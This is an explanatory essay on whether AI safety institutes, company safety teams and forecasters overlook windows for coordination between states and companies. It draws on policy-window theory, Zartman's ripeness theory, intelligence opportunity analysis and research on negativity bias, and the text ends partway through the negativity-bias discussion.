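# Do AI risk warning institutions overlook windows of opportunity for coordination?

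## The claim, the institutions and what counts as a window

AI warning institutions are organisations whose job includes telling decision-makers about dangers from artificial intelligence before those dangers arrive. They include government AI safety institutes, the safety teams of AI companies, independent evaluators and forecasters. Their best-known work concerns threats, such as whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank. Because of this focus, they might not notice windows of opportunity, which are times when it is easier for rival states and companies to reach agreements or for people to raise money for safety.

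*Coordination* here means that states or companies change their behavior on the understanding that the others will too, whether by treaty, joint statement, shared standard or parallel restraint. A *window of opportunity* is a limited period when an agreement or safety investment is much easier to obtain than before or after.

### The institutions

Britain founded the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers expected its tests of new models to provide early warning, and said it would not be a regulator. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute and placed it in the Cabinet Office. The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than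 100 technical staff, tests leading models before their release, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Other countries have followed, including Australia, which opened its own AI security centre in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI in general. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's duties include testing models for capabilities that may threaten national security, assessing foreign systems, and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Companies take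 part voluntarily. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with NIST in May 2026. The centre's assessment team writes reports, briefings and memos for the US government, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

Company safety teams test their employers' own models and apply a *safety framework*, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the main ones. Anthropic's uses a ladder of AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's uses "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind's uses Critical Capability Levels. Each company promises to withhold a model that crosses a threshold until the required safeguards are ready. Independent evaluators run similar tests, and the non-profit METR is probably the best known of them. Forecasters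 estimate when particular capabilities or dangers will arrive. Some work in small research groups, and others pool many people's guesses on platforms such as Metaculus.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about missed windows combines several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Windows for AI coordination or safety investment arise, and people can recognise them at the time, on the evidence they then have.
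2. AI warning institutions look for windows less than they look for threats.
3. Nobody else reliably reports windows to the people who could act on them.
4. The world loses agreements or safety investments as a result.

All four premises have to hold. Premise 2 is the easiest to check, since the institutions publish their mandates and much of their work. But it could be true and harmless, because diplomats, ministers' advisers, think tanks and campaigners also look for openings and may do it well enough to make up for what a safety institute misses. Premise 4 is the hardest to check, because it requires knowing what the parties would have agreed to if somebody had asked.

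Premises 1 and 3 are also in some tension. For both to hold, an institute has to be able to recognise a window in time while the ministers and chief executives concerned do not see it themselves. Such windows may well exist, for instance where each side knows only its own willingness to deal. But only these windows support the claim, and they are a narrower class than "moments when agreement was possible".

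### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises as one in which problems, solutions and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. He was arguing against the view that government works in orderly steps, in which a politician identifies a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best.

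*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives a full account of Kingdon's theory, in which three streams run at the same time. The problem stream consists of the matters competing for policymakers' attention, which is scarce and shifts abruptly. A dramatic event can capture that attention, but often only briefly unless it confirms an existing worry. The policy stream consists of solutions, and it moves slowly. Researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups circulate proposals and soften them until they seem technically feasible, affordable, acceptable to the public and likely to get a hearing from elected leaders. The politics stream concerns whether policymakers have the motive and opportunity to act. A new government, a shift in the balance of power in Congress or a swing in the national mood may provide these.

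A window opens when the three streams meet. Usually someone has to join them, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They keep a favoured solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to, because attention moves too fast for anyone to start drafting once it arrives. According to the summary in the Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, the window closes when the crisis passes, a key official leaves, the problem seems fixed or no single proposal emerges.

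Zahariadis's comparison of privatisation in three countries shows how much windows vary in their details. In Britain, a new government did not want to invest in nationalised industries, and the telephone network was technically easier to sell than the railways. In France, the aim of encouraging competition mattered more. Germany's window was linked to reunification.

The framework suggests that an institute adds to the problem stream when it publishes an alarming test result. So does a *warning shot*, an alarming AI incident short of catastrophe that could change what the public and governments will support. Whether either opens a window also depends on whether a workable proposal is ready and leaders have some reason to adopt it. To detect windows, an institute would therefore have to follow legislative drafts and election calendars as well as AI models.

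Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone exploits them. This matters for the fourth premise because, if windows normally go unused, an unused AI window is weak evidence that a warning institution did anything wrong.

The framework's loose definitions limit its value for detecting windows. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts said they applied it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) observe that it is not certain in advance who the agents in the process are. With definitions this loose, a historian can nearly always find three streams that met shortly before a law passed. Spotting the meeting beforehand is harder, and Cairney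 and Zahariadis themselves call major policy change difficult to predict.

### Ripeness

Kingdon was describing how a single government comes to act. An agreement between rivals needs willingness on both sides at once, and for that the usual reference is I. William Zartman's theory of *ripeness*, the condition in which parties to a conflict are ready to negotiate seriously. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, requires two perceptions:

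- A mutually hurting stalemate. Each party believes that it cannot escalate its way to victory and that the deadlock is costing it dearly, though the costs need not be equal or of the same kind. A catastrophe that is approaching, or that the parties have only just avoided, sharpens this.
- A way out. Each party believes that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. Neither needs to have a particular solution in mind.

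Zartman also uses game theory to describe the change. The parties stop seeing their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by holding out whatever the other does, and start seeing it as a game of chicken, where both do worst if both hold out.

El Salvador's civil war illustrates the shift. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but they could not dislodge the government or spark a popular uprising. The rebels learned from the attack that they would not win by force, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, said serious negotiation became possible at that point.

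Ripeness depends on what the parties perceive. If they do not feel stuck, the moment is not ripe, however hopeless their position looks from outside. An observer therefore has to collect both what leaders say about pain, deadlock and the chance of a deal, and the objective record of casualties and costs that makes such statements believable. Zartman writes that "research and intelligence" are needed to establish whether the components of ripeness exist. A ripe moment may be brief or last for years, and failing to act on it can hasten its end, because the parties lose faith in a negotiated exit. This is about as direct an argument as the literature offers for assigning someone to watch for such moments.

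Skilled observers still disagree about whether a moment is ripe. James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 as Yugoslavia was breaking up and reported to President Bush that there would be no serious dialogue until the parties felt "a greater sense of urgency and danger". Richard Holbrooke, who later led the American effort to end the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading". Some critics allege that the whole theory is circular because ripeness is inferred from the success that followed it. Zartman replies that the signs of ripeness can be found without reference to the result, and that ripeness is necessary for negotiation but not sufficient. His reply matters here because it allows for a ripe moment that nobody used.

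Waiting for a hurting stalemate is grim, so Zartman also considered whether an attractive prospect could lead parties to negotiate. Such a prospect is called a *mutually enticing opportunity*, a settlement that draws both parties because it promises each a better future. Zartman later wrote in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007) that the stalemate pushes the parties into talks and the way out pulls them towards a solution. During the talks, they have to turn that way out into an enticing opportunity. Enticement seldom starts negotiations by itself. In 2000 Zartman could point to few cases, chiefly the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East.

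At first sight, applying this idea to AI counts against the claim. Companies and states that compete to build AI are not obviously in a painful deadlock, and some of them think they can win. Zartman regarded preventive diplomacy as unpromising because ripeness is hard to reach so long before the pain begins. On that view, many supposed windows for early AI agreements would be *false windows*, situations that look favourable but in which no acceptable agreement is available.

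South Africa offers a partial answer, because the parties who negotiated there between 1990 and 1994 acted, in Zartman's account, more on the prospect of catastrophe than on casualties already suffered. If expected harm can push parties to negotiate as present suffering does, then a credible threat report may itself help make a conflict ripe for negotiation. Watching for threats and watching for windows would then be less opposed than the claim assumes, though the institute that wrote the report would still have to notice its effect.

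### Windows that close without a crisis

Kingdon's windows and Zartman's ripe moments often begin with an event that people notice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe opportunities that are already open and will close as technology advances or precedents are set. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over research from humans and compress perhaps a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They argue that some problems can wait for help from the very capable AI that would result, but that the chance to deal with others will have gone by then.

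One reason to start early is that decisions made now can set precedents. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they note that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Another reason is that treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and better AI would not necessarily speed up the humans involved, so work that starts when the need becomes obvious may start too late.

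Their most striking argument concerns what they call a veil of ignorance. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, both could gain from a binding promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose that a government has a 20% chance of winning everything, and that the alternative is a guaranteed 20% share. Write *u(s)* for the value it places on a share *s* of power and resources. It prefers the guarantee if

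*u*(0.2) > 0.2 × *u*(1) + 0.8 × *u*(0).

This holds for any government that values each additional slice less than the one before. If value grows as the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. But once a government has won, it compares *u*(1) with *u*(0.2) and has no reason to share. The same reasoning applies inside a country, where nearly everyone may support limits on seizing power as long as nobody knows who could seize it.

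The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the commitments being binding, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very challenging. If neither government can trust the other to keep its word after winning, no acceptable agreement exists and the window is false.

They also list reasons why mutually beneficial deals in general fail to happen. The parties may never discover the opportunity, the costs of making the deal may be too high, somebody may not reveal private information, or somebody may be unable to credibly promise to comply. Better monitoring for opportunities would clearly help only with the first problem. The others call for lawyers, mediators and methods of verification, and an institute that reported the opportunity would not remove them.

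A veil-of-ignorance window has no definite start and shrinks gradually as the likely winner becomes clearer, so an observer waiting for a crisis would miss it. A warning institution might have an advantage here, since it already tracks who is ahead and how fast the gap is changing.

### Sorting the cases

When a promising moment passes and no agreement follows, one of four things has happened:

1. The institution did not see the window.
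2. It saw the window and did not report it.
3. It reported the window, and the people who could have acted did not.
4. There was no real window.

A warning institution fails only if it sees a window and does not report it, or does not see one when the evidence was within its reach at the time. A *missed window* is one that existed, could have been recognised and was not used. If decision-makers received a report and did not act, the window was still missed, but the fault is theirs. In an *opportunity report*, the institution tells decision-makers that a window may be open, what the evidence is, how long the window may last and who would have to act, so a hopeful remark in a meeting does not count.

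In an invented example, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model that comes close to giving useful help with biological weapons. In March, while a government institute is testing both models, each company tells the institute's staff in confidence that it would like three more months to improve its safeguards and would take them if its rival did the same. Alder has promised investors a launch in June. The companies are wary of talking to each other directly, partly because of competition law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had this difficulty in mind when it suggested in 2023 that the British institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

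Suppose both companies launch in June. Perhaps separate teams tested the two models and nobody connected the two remarks, in which case the institute did not see the window. Perhaps one official did connect them, but the report form had room only for hazards, so the institute failed to report the window. Perhaps the institute told the minister in April, but the minister was busy with a budget and did not act. Or perhaps Birch's staff had only been polite, and its board would have refused any delay. In that case there was no window, and an opportunity report would have been mistaken, though perhaps reasonable given what the institute knew.

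All four versions look the same from outside, because each ends with two launches and no agreement. Anyone applying the test must first ask whether the window was real, and the evidence may be in board minutes that stay unpublished for decades. A minister's inaction is especially hard to interpret, since it may be neglect or the minister may have learned that Birch was bluffing. In real cases, it will often remain unclear whether nobody acted on a report or the window never existed.

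### Whether anyone has measured it

No published study appears to have tested the claim directly. Such a test would need a list of windows for AI coordination compiled without regard to whether anyone used them, the reports that warning institutions wrote at the time, and some evidence of what each party would have accepted.

Mengesha's paper, written for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, comes closest to this claim. Mengesha argues that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the capacity to coordinate when prevention fails. The frameworks have clear triggers, but these are internal. No company knows how the others would respond, so in a crisis they would be having the important conversations for the first time. Mengesha attributes this to incentives: everyone benefits from readiness, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps resources in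 reserve. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that".

For companies, this supports part of the second premise. But responding together to an accident is different from noticing that an agreement has become possible, and Mengesha does not count lost agreements. One point in the paper also supports the other side. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay or what would happen if they crossed it. An evaluator who reduces that uncertainty may make an agreement easier to reach, even without looking for a window.

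So the case has to rest on indirect evidence. Some comes from intelligence services, which practise *opportunity analysis*, the search for circumstances that decision-makers could use to advance their aims. Some comes from psychological research on *negativity bias*, the tendency for bad information to affect attention, memory and judgement more than equally strong good information. Diplomatic history supplies cases whose archives have since opened, and the institutions' own publications show what they look for. This evidence gives the least support to the fourth premise, that the world loses AI agreements this way.

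## How intelligence services look for opportunities

Intelligence services were warning governments about danger long before AI safety institutes existed. If watching for threats makes people miss opportunities, the problem should be visible in these services. Under American doctrine, analysts are also supposed to look for both.

Jack Davis, who wrote about analysis for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, held that analysts should warn officials about dangers and also alert them to "perceived openings to advance US policy objectives" (Davis, 2003). Fingar, who helped design the reforms of American analysis that began in 2005, lists three purposes in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*: to provide warning, reduce uncertainty and identify opportunities. He adds that learning why a country is cheating on a treaty may be more useful than learning that it is. For example, a government might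 accept a guarantee if it cheats because it fears attack, but probably not if it cheats for advantage.

Some specialists treat opportunities as part of warning. According to The Cipher Brief's review of their textbook, John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who taught the subject at the National Intelligence University, define strategic warning as alerting leaders to threats and opportunities that require a decision to "deter, defend against, or exploit". In *Intelligence Failure Reframed*, Gentry (2008) counts a state's failure to produce or use information about opportunities as an intelligence failure. By that standard, missed opportunities and missed attacks are both intelligence failures, but the definition covers the whole state, so it does not distinguish an agency that failed to notice an opportunity from a minister who failed to act on it.

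Davis's own definition of *warning analysis* is narrower and covers only preventing or limiting damage from threats, not finding openings. But in the same paper Davis urges warning analysts to do opportunity analysis too, by identifying and weighing what the United States could do to make the damage less likely or less severe. Davis adds that strategic warning analysts especially need training in it. A safety institute is more like a warning office than a whole intelligence service, so Davis's doctrine supports asking the people who watch for danger to look for windows as well, at least windows that would reduce the dangers they report.

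### What analysts mean by warning and opportunity

Davis divides warning into tactical and strategic. Tactical warning is meant to identify when, where and how a particular attack will come. Strategic warning covers changes in the level or character of a danger, well before there are signs of a specific incident, so that officials can prepare. Davis compares this to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still buy better locks. Much of what AI safety institutes do, such as reporting that models are getting better at hacking, is strategic warning.

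Strategic warning can be sound and still change little. On Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before September 11, 2001, and officials believed it. The government still did not take protective measures that matched the warning. If a government can underreact to a warning of a major attack that its officials believe, it could easily underreact to a report that an agreement might be possible.

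The word "opportunity" has a particular flavour in this literature. Davis, in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reproduces a list from the National Strategy Information Center, a think tank, of what opportunity analysis should identify:

- chances to advance American interests through diplomatic, military and economic means, public diplomacy and covert action
- the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders, parties and movements
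- factors that the United States can influence
- the likely effects of American actions on foreign societies

Much of this work is about gaining an advantage over a rival. Davis cites Doug MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, who compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan, then watches the game through binoculars for openings to exploit, but does not predict the score. Coordination needs an opening that both sides would welcome, and an analyst who has learned to look for a rival's weak points could overlook the rival's reasons to agree. The method would still be useful for AI agreements, but analysts would need to ask what both sides would welcome.

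### Proctor's theory of warning

Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, tried to build a theory of warning from what its practitioners write and say. Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network, used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher labels the ideas in texts and interviews, then groups the labels until a structure emerges. Proctor first drew 227 entries from manuals, articles and book chapters and gave them 169 distinct labels. Proctor then held discussions with 11 people from across the intelligence community between March and May 2023, and added notes from a workshop of about 25. Those conversations and a few more documents added 231 entries and 96 new labels. Proctor stopped when new material no longer changed the structure.

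Seven principles came out of this. Several would apply to an opportunity report with little change:

- Warning has to leave decision-makers enough time to decide whether and how to act.
- It has to be explicit, and go to somebody with the authority to act. Proctor objects to the common practice of publishing a routine product and hoping that the right person takes it as a warning.
- It should prompt a distinct decision, which may be a decision to do nothing.
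- It depends on trust between analysts and policymakers, each of whom needs to understand the other's work.

Another principle is that warning requires its own mindset, in which analysts consider what is possible as well as what is most likely. This principle might also apply to opportunities, since an agreement between rivals usually looks unlikely until shortly before it happens. But Proctor ties the mindset to surprise and danger, and leaves open whether it would help anyone find opportunities.

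Proctor is inconsistent about whether warning covers opportunities. Proctor writes in the monograph's summary that warning ensures decision-makers understand the "threats and opportunities they face", but all three of its formal definitions, of warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset, refer only to threats, and Proctor leaves "opportunity warning" to future research. The idea that warning practitioners should become better at finding opportunities to deal with threats came mainly from serving intelligence staff and recent literature. This is decent evidence that some practitioners see a gap, but it doesn't show how many do, because Proctor recorded a repeated idea again only when its context was sufficiently different.

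Proctor leaves open whether an "opportunity" means only a chance to make a threat less likely or less harmful, or also a chance to gain something good. For AI, the narrow meaning covers most of the windows that matter. A joint delay in releasing a dangerous model would reduce a threat, and so would new money for safety research. An institute could therefore look for these windows without claiming a new purpose.

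### How an opportunity analysis is done

Davis, who also calls this work "action analysis", describes its parts in several places but doesn't set them out as one procedure. Together with Fingar's advice, they suggest five steps. To show how an analyst might look for overlooked dangers, Davis invents a country X, whose pro-American government seems safe as long as its security forces stay loyal. Suppose instead that American officials want X's government to open talks with its populist opponents.

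1. **Start from the policymaker's aim.** The analyst finds out what officials want, what they already know and when they will decide. Davis's advice is to frame the question as a policymaker would and then answer it as an intelligence professional. The question here is what would bring the government to the table, whereas a threat analyst would ask what might bring it down.
2. **Work out what the other players need and where they disagree.** In X, populism is growing among junior officers, who may not obey elitist senior officers if ordered to crush protests. The government may therefore have more reason to negotiate than it admits. The populist leaders are feuding with one another, so it is unclear who could negotiate for them.
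3. **Find the points where action could change the outcome.** Washington can do little about the politics of junior officers. It could help to repair the country's antiquated food distribution network in return for talks, or encourage a truce among the populists so that the government has someone to negotiate with.
4. **Estimate the chance and cost of each action.** Davis asks analysts to discuss the options in cost-benefit terms.
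5. **Choose indicators that the window is opening or closing.** Davis suggests watching informal newsletters, church sermons and the price of rice, which tracks the popular mood. Rising prices and a truce among the populists might mean that the window is opening. A purge of junior officers might mean that it is closing, because the government would feel secure again.

The fourth step differs from the usual way of ranking threats. Proctor describes ranking them by the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. With an opportunity, what counts is the difference that acting would make. If *p*₀ is the chance of success without the action, *p*₁ the chance with it, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of trying, then the action is worth

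(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* − *C*.

Suppose success is worth 100 and an attempt uses resources worth 5. An action that raises the chance of talks from 10% to 30% has a net value of 15 (20 minus 5). One that raises it from 80% to 85% has a net value of zero, even though talks are much more likely in that case. An analyst who reported only how likely an agreement was would direct officials to the second case, where the action is worth less.

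The analyst identifies and evaluates options, while the policymaker recommends and chooses. Davis thinks this division of labour is enough to keep analysts out of advocacy.

### Testing the assumptions

The last step depends on knowing which assumptions the analysis relies on. Davis's *Defining The Analytic Mission* describes a technique for this called linchpin analysis. The analyst lists the uncertain factors most likely to determine the outcome, then states a working assumption, or linchpin, about each. The analyst then presents the evidence for each linchpin and, finally, describes what would show that it was wrong and what sudden events could reverse the expected course.

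Linchpin analysis is a general forecasting tool, but it suits opportunities well because the analyst must state the assumption most likely to make an opportunity look real when it isn't. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, the AI companies that each told an institute they would delay a launch if the other did, the main linchpin is the assumption that Birch's staff spoke for its board. An analyst who had written that down would know to check it before approaching a minister.

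A threat-indicator list is a simpler list of observable events that must happen, or very probably will, before an attack, such as moving troops to a border or stockpiling supplies. Proctor reports broad agreement that a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique to the threat. As indicators appear, the Defense Warning Network can raise its "watch condition" through four levels, from conditions in which a crisis could arise to an imminent crisis.

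Analysts use a list of attack indicators to track another party's preparations for an event that will occur unless someone prevents it. A window of opportunity may lead to nothing unless someone acts, so its indicators also have to cover the observer's own side, including whether a minister has time and whether a proposal is ready. Indicators of opportunity are also harder to improve. Analysts can compare attack indicators with past attacks, but a window that nobody used leaves no event to compare with, and the record of successful negotiations is a biased sample.

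### How much opportunity analysis services produce

Davis, Fingar and Proctor don't say how many opportunity analyses analysts write, or what share of their output these make up. Davis wrote in 2002 that the CIA's analytic directorate "regularly underscored" such work as a central product, but managers' emphasis on it doesn't show how much of it analysts wrote.

The nearest thing to outside evidence is a set of five post-mortems, published between 1996 and 1998, in which Davis finds general dissatisfaction with how well analysis served policymakers. A task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, concluded that officials outside the Defense Department too often considered analysis unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. A working group convened by the National Strategy Information Center, which included Davis, came closest to the present question, concluding that analysis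 should help policymakers shape the future rather than predict it. But these panels were judging usefulness in general, and the Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress had asked to assess the ballistic missile threat, instead wanted analysts to give more attention to plausible dangers worse than the ones they expected.

Official definitions are firmer evidence, since anyone can read them. The Pentagon's 2017 warning handbook defines warning as a communication about threats, and current Pentagon doctrine refers to information that forewarns of hostile actions or intentions. Proctor finds that several writings on warning mention opportunities to counter threats, but that the overriding focus is on the threats themselves. Similarly, most of the case studies that analysts learn from concern surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War. *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*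 (2025) discusses a more recent set that adds nontraditional warnings, but the set's traditional cases are about dangers such as military attack and terrorism.

This evidence supports the second premise for warning specialists. It gives weaker support for analysts as a whole, partly because much opportunity analysis is never written down. Davis (2003) reports that analysts usually deliver it orally, in telephone calls, office briefings and interagency meetings. Counting written reports would therefore underestimate how much of it they do, perhaps badly. Judging an AI institute by its publications has the same problem, since its staff may mention opportunities to ministers in conversation.

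### Why there may be less of it

Practitioners offer several explanations for the emphasis on threats. Most rest on experience rather than measurement.

Intelligence services may focus more on threats than on opportunities partly because analysts suffer more for missing a threat than for missing an opportunity. Proctor notes that people often use "intelligence failure" to mean a failure to warn, and traces the development of the American intelligence community partly to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Proctor quotes an earlier writer's view that superiors forgive a false alarm much more easily than a missed event. Other writers disagree, pointing out that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions. None of these writers compares the careers of analysts who missed threats with those of analysts who missed opportunities, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

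Another explanation is demand from policymakers. Fingar argues that officials' desire for "no surprises" pushes analysts towards commentary on the latest events, and found the market for long-range strategic analysis "both small and episodic". Proctor adds that many agencies judge analysts by how many products they publish, which rewards quick work on current topics. Both accounts are first-hand, though Fingar admits that judgements about the success of the reforms are "largely subjective and impressionistic". But pressure to cover current events also displaces long-range work on threats, so it cannot by itself explain why opportunities are neglected more.

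Davis (2003) gives analysts the double mission, but suggests choosing topics for strategic warning by polling policymakers on the developments they fear most, the ones "that keep them awake at night". Davis proposes no matching poll about what they hope to achieve. An office that chose its topics this way would produce mostly threat reports even if its analysts had no bias.

Analysts may also hold back from pointing out opportunities because they fear seeming to advocate a policy. In 1993 and 1994 Davis and a colleague, L. Keith Gardiner, taught a CIA workshop on reaching policymakers through opportunity analysis, which ran about a dozen times. Participants objected that such close support for officials would encourage politicisation, the bending of analysis to suit a policy. Whether this worry affected what analysts wrote is a matter of inference. Davis later wrote that their continued "shyness"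 about putting action analysis in writing "probably" reflected doubts about the ethics of getting involved, along with a poor understanding of how policy is made. On the second point, a head of CIA analysis had said in the early 1980s that the agency's analysts knew how every other government worked but not their own.

Warning and advocacy are less distinct than the objection assumes, because threat reports can push policy too. Proctor observes that if a warning succeeds only when somebody acts on it, the analyst who gives it is in effect arguing for action. A threat report can even serve the same purpose as an opportunity report. Davis cites the early 1990s, when strategic warning helped the United States use diplomacy to defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan.

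Officials may also seldom need an analyst to tell them about an opening. One official who had been spending more than 60 hours a week on an important negotiation felt insulted when the CIA sent an article recounting the week's events. "I am the story," the official complained, and asked the agency to send only what the official didn't already know. Another official, a former analyst, said that policy decisions stall for many reasons, but a lack of well-timed intelligence is not one of them. These anecdotes count against the third premise, that nobody else reliably reports windows. But the first official was already inside a negotiation. Before talks begin, there may be no official this well informed, and in a case like Alder and Birch's, the evaluator may be the only one who has heard from both sides.

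## Negativity bias, and when watching threats first is sound

Mandates, demand from officials and career incentives may all push warning specialists towards threats. Psychologists offer a more general explanation, negativity bias, which is the tendency to react more strongly to bad news than to good. If that is the cause, a new mandate would not fix the problem, because the same people would still be reading the evidence. But a preference for threats does not prove bias. Watching threats first may be sensible, since a missed danger can do far more harm than a missed chance.

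### Two reviews

Much of the later research builds on two reviews that psychologists published independently in 2001. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) compared the effects of good and bad in fields from marriage to memory, and found that bad had the stronger effect in nearly all of them. In one study it cites, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect. In another, living close together raised people's chances of becoming friends, but raised their chances of becoming enemies even more.

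Baumeister and colleagues used a looser method than a modern systematic review. Searching databases for words like "good" and "bad" was hopeless, so they emailed a list of personality and social psychologists and used the roughly 100 replies as a starting point for searching topic by topic. The psychologists may have remembered striking examples better than studies that found nothing. But the team wanted to find exceptions, which would have given them a richer theory, and found hardly any.

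Many of the comparisons are also uneven. A well-known study compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents, but nobody can show that those two events are equal in size. Studies of money avoid this problem because people can imagine losing or gaining the same sum. They expect the loss to hurt more than the gain would please.

Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided the bias into four forms:

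- Potency: a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same size.
- Steeper gradients: as an event approaches, a bad one becomes more unpleasant faster than a good one becomes more attractive. They call the evidence for this minimal.
- Dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Someone might find losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, and still dislike getting both.
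- Differentiation: people have more words and more responses for bad things than for good ones.

Dominance probably matters most for coordination, because any agreement between rivals combines a benefit with the risk that the other side will cheat. Rozin and Royzman describe a survey that asked a few hundred students how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his or her own life each time, to be forgiven. The median answer was 25. A government that has broken one promise may similarly need to keep many before its rivals believe it.

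Rozin and Royzman also noticed that "risk" means an uncertain bad outcome, but English has no equally plain word for an uncertain good one. Nobody says that a patient has "a 50% opportunity of walking again". Almost all of the 17 languages they surveyed with a colleague have the same gap, which makes an opportunity report slightly harder to write.

### Reactions to the news

The early evidence came mostly from small British and American samples, and often involved materials with little connection to politics. Soroka and McAdams (2015), in *News, Politics, and Negativity*, used more realistic material, showing Canadian television news to 63 people who wore sensors. Negative stories produced stronger and longer-lasting bodily reactions than positive ones.

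Stuart Soroka then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir, in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. Warren (2019) reports in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* that 1,156 people in 17 countries each watched five BBC reports and two local ones. The good news included a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, and the bad news a war crimes investigation. Heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, were both higher on average during the negative clips.

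Individual reactions varied widely around the average. Most people reacted more as a clip became more negative, but many showed no change or reacted less. Country explained little of the difference between individuals, though the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that some countries showed no statistically significant bias. Given this variation, an institute could probably find staff who would notice good news. The finger sensors also measure how aroused people are, not what they conclude, so the results are weak evidence of how people would judge whether a rival wants a deal.

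Clicks on headlines come closer to measuring what people choose to read. The website Upworthy used to show visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these randomised trials in which the headline varied, covering about 53,700 headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

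These are relative changes to a small number. Readers clicked on the average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. Sad words attracted clicks, but words associated with fear put readers off, which was the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Warning bodies use fearful language much more than sad language.

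Matias (2024), who had helped publish the archive, later reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned readers at random, probably because a server cache gave everyone the same headline for a time. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers a wider set of experiments, with results that are harder to reconcile with a general rule. Across more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms worldwide, negative wording had no effect on average, helping on some platforms and hurting on others. In follow-up experiments, people looking for credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while the same language could appeal to people looking for enjoyment. Ministers reading a safety institute's report are presumably looking for credible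 information. If they react as the readers looking for it did, alarming language may lead them to engage less with the report.

### Explanations without a bias

Psychologists have also documented biases towards the positive. People use positive words more often than negative ones in every language researchers have checked, a pattern known as the Pollyanna hypothesis. According to Baumeister and colleagues, people asked to attribute traits to someone choose positive ones about 62% of the time. Rozin and Royzman concede that they are in a "peculiar position", describing a basic tendency when there is good evidence for the opposite one.

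The two may be compatible because bad events are rarer than good ones, so it makes sense to assume that things are fine and pay close attention when they are not. Information theory measures how surprising an event is as −log₂(*p*), where *p* is its probability. If nine events in ten are good, a good event carries about 0.15 bits of information and a bad one about 3.3. Even an unbiased observer would therefore find each bad event about 22 times as informative as a good one.

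Rozin and Royzman reply that rarity cannot fully explain negativity bias. Heroic rescues are about as rare as murders, yet one rescue does not make up for one murder.

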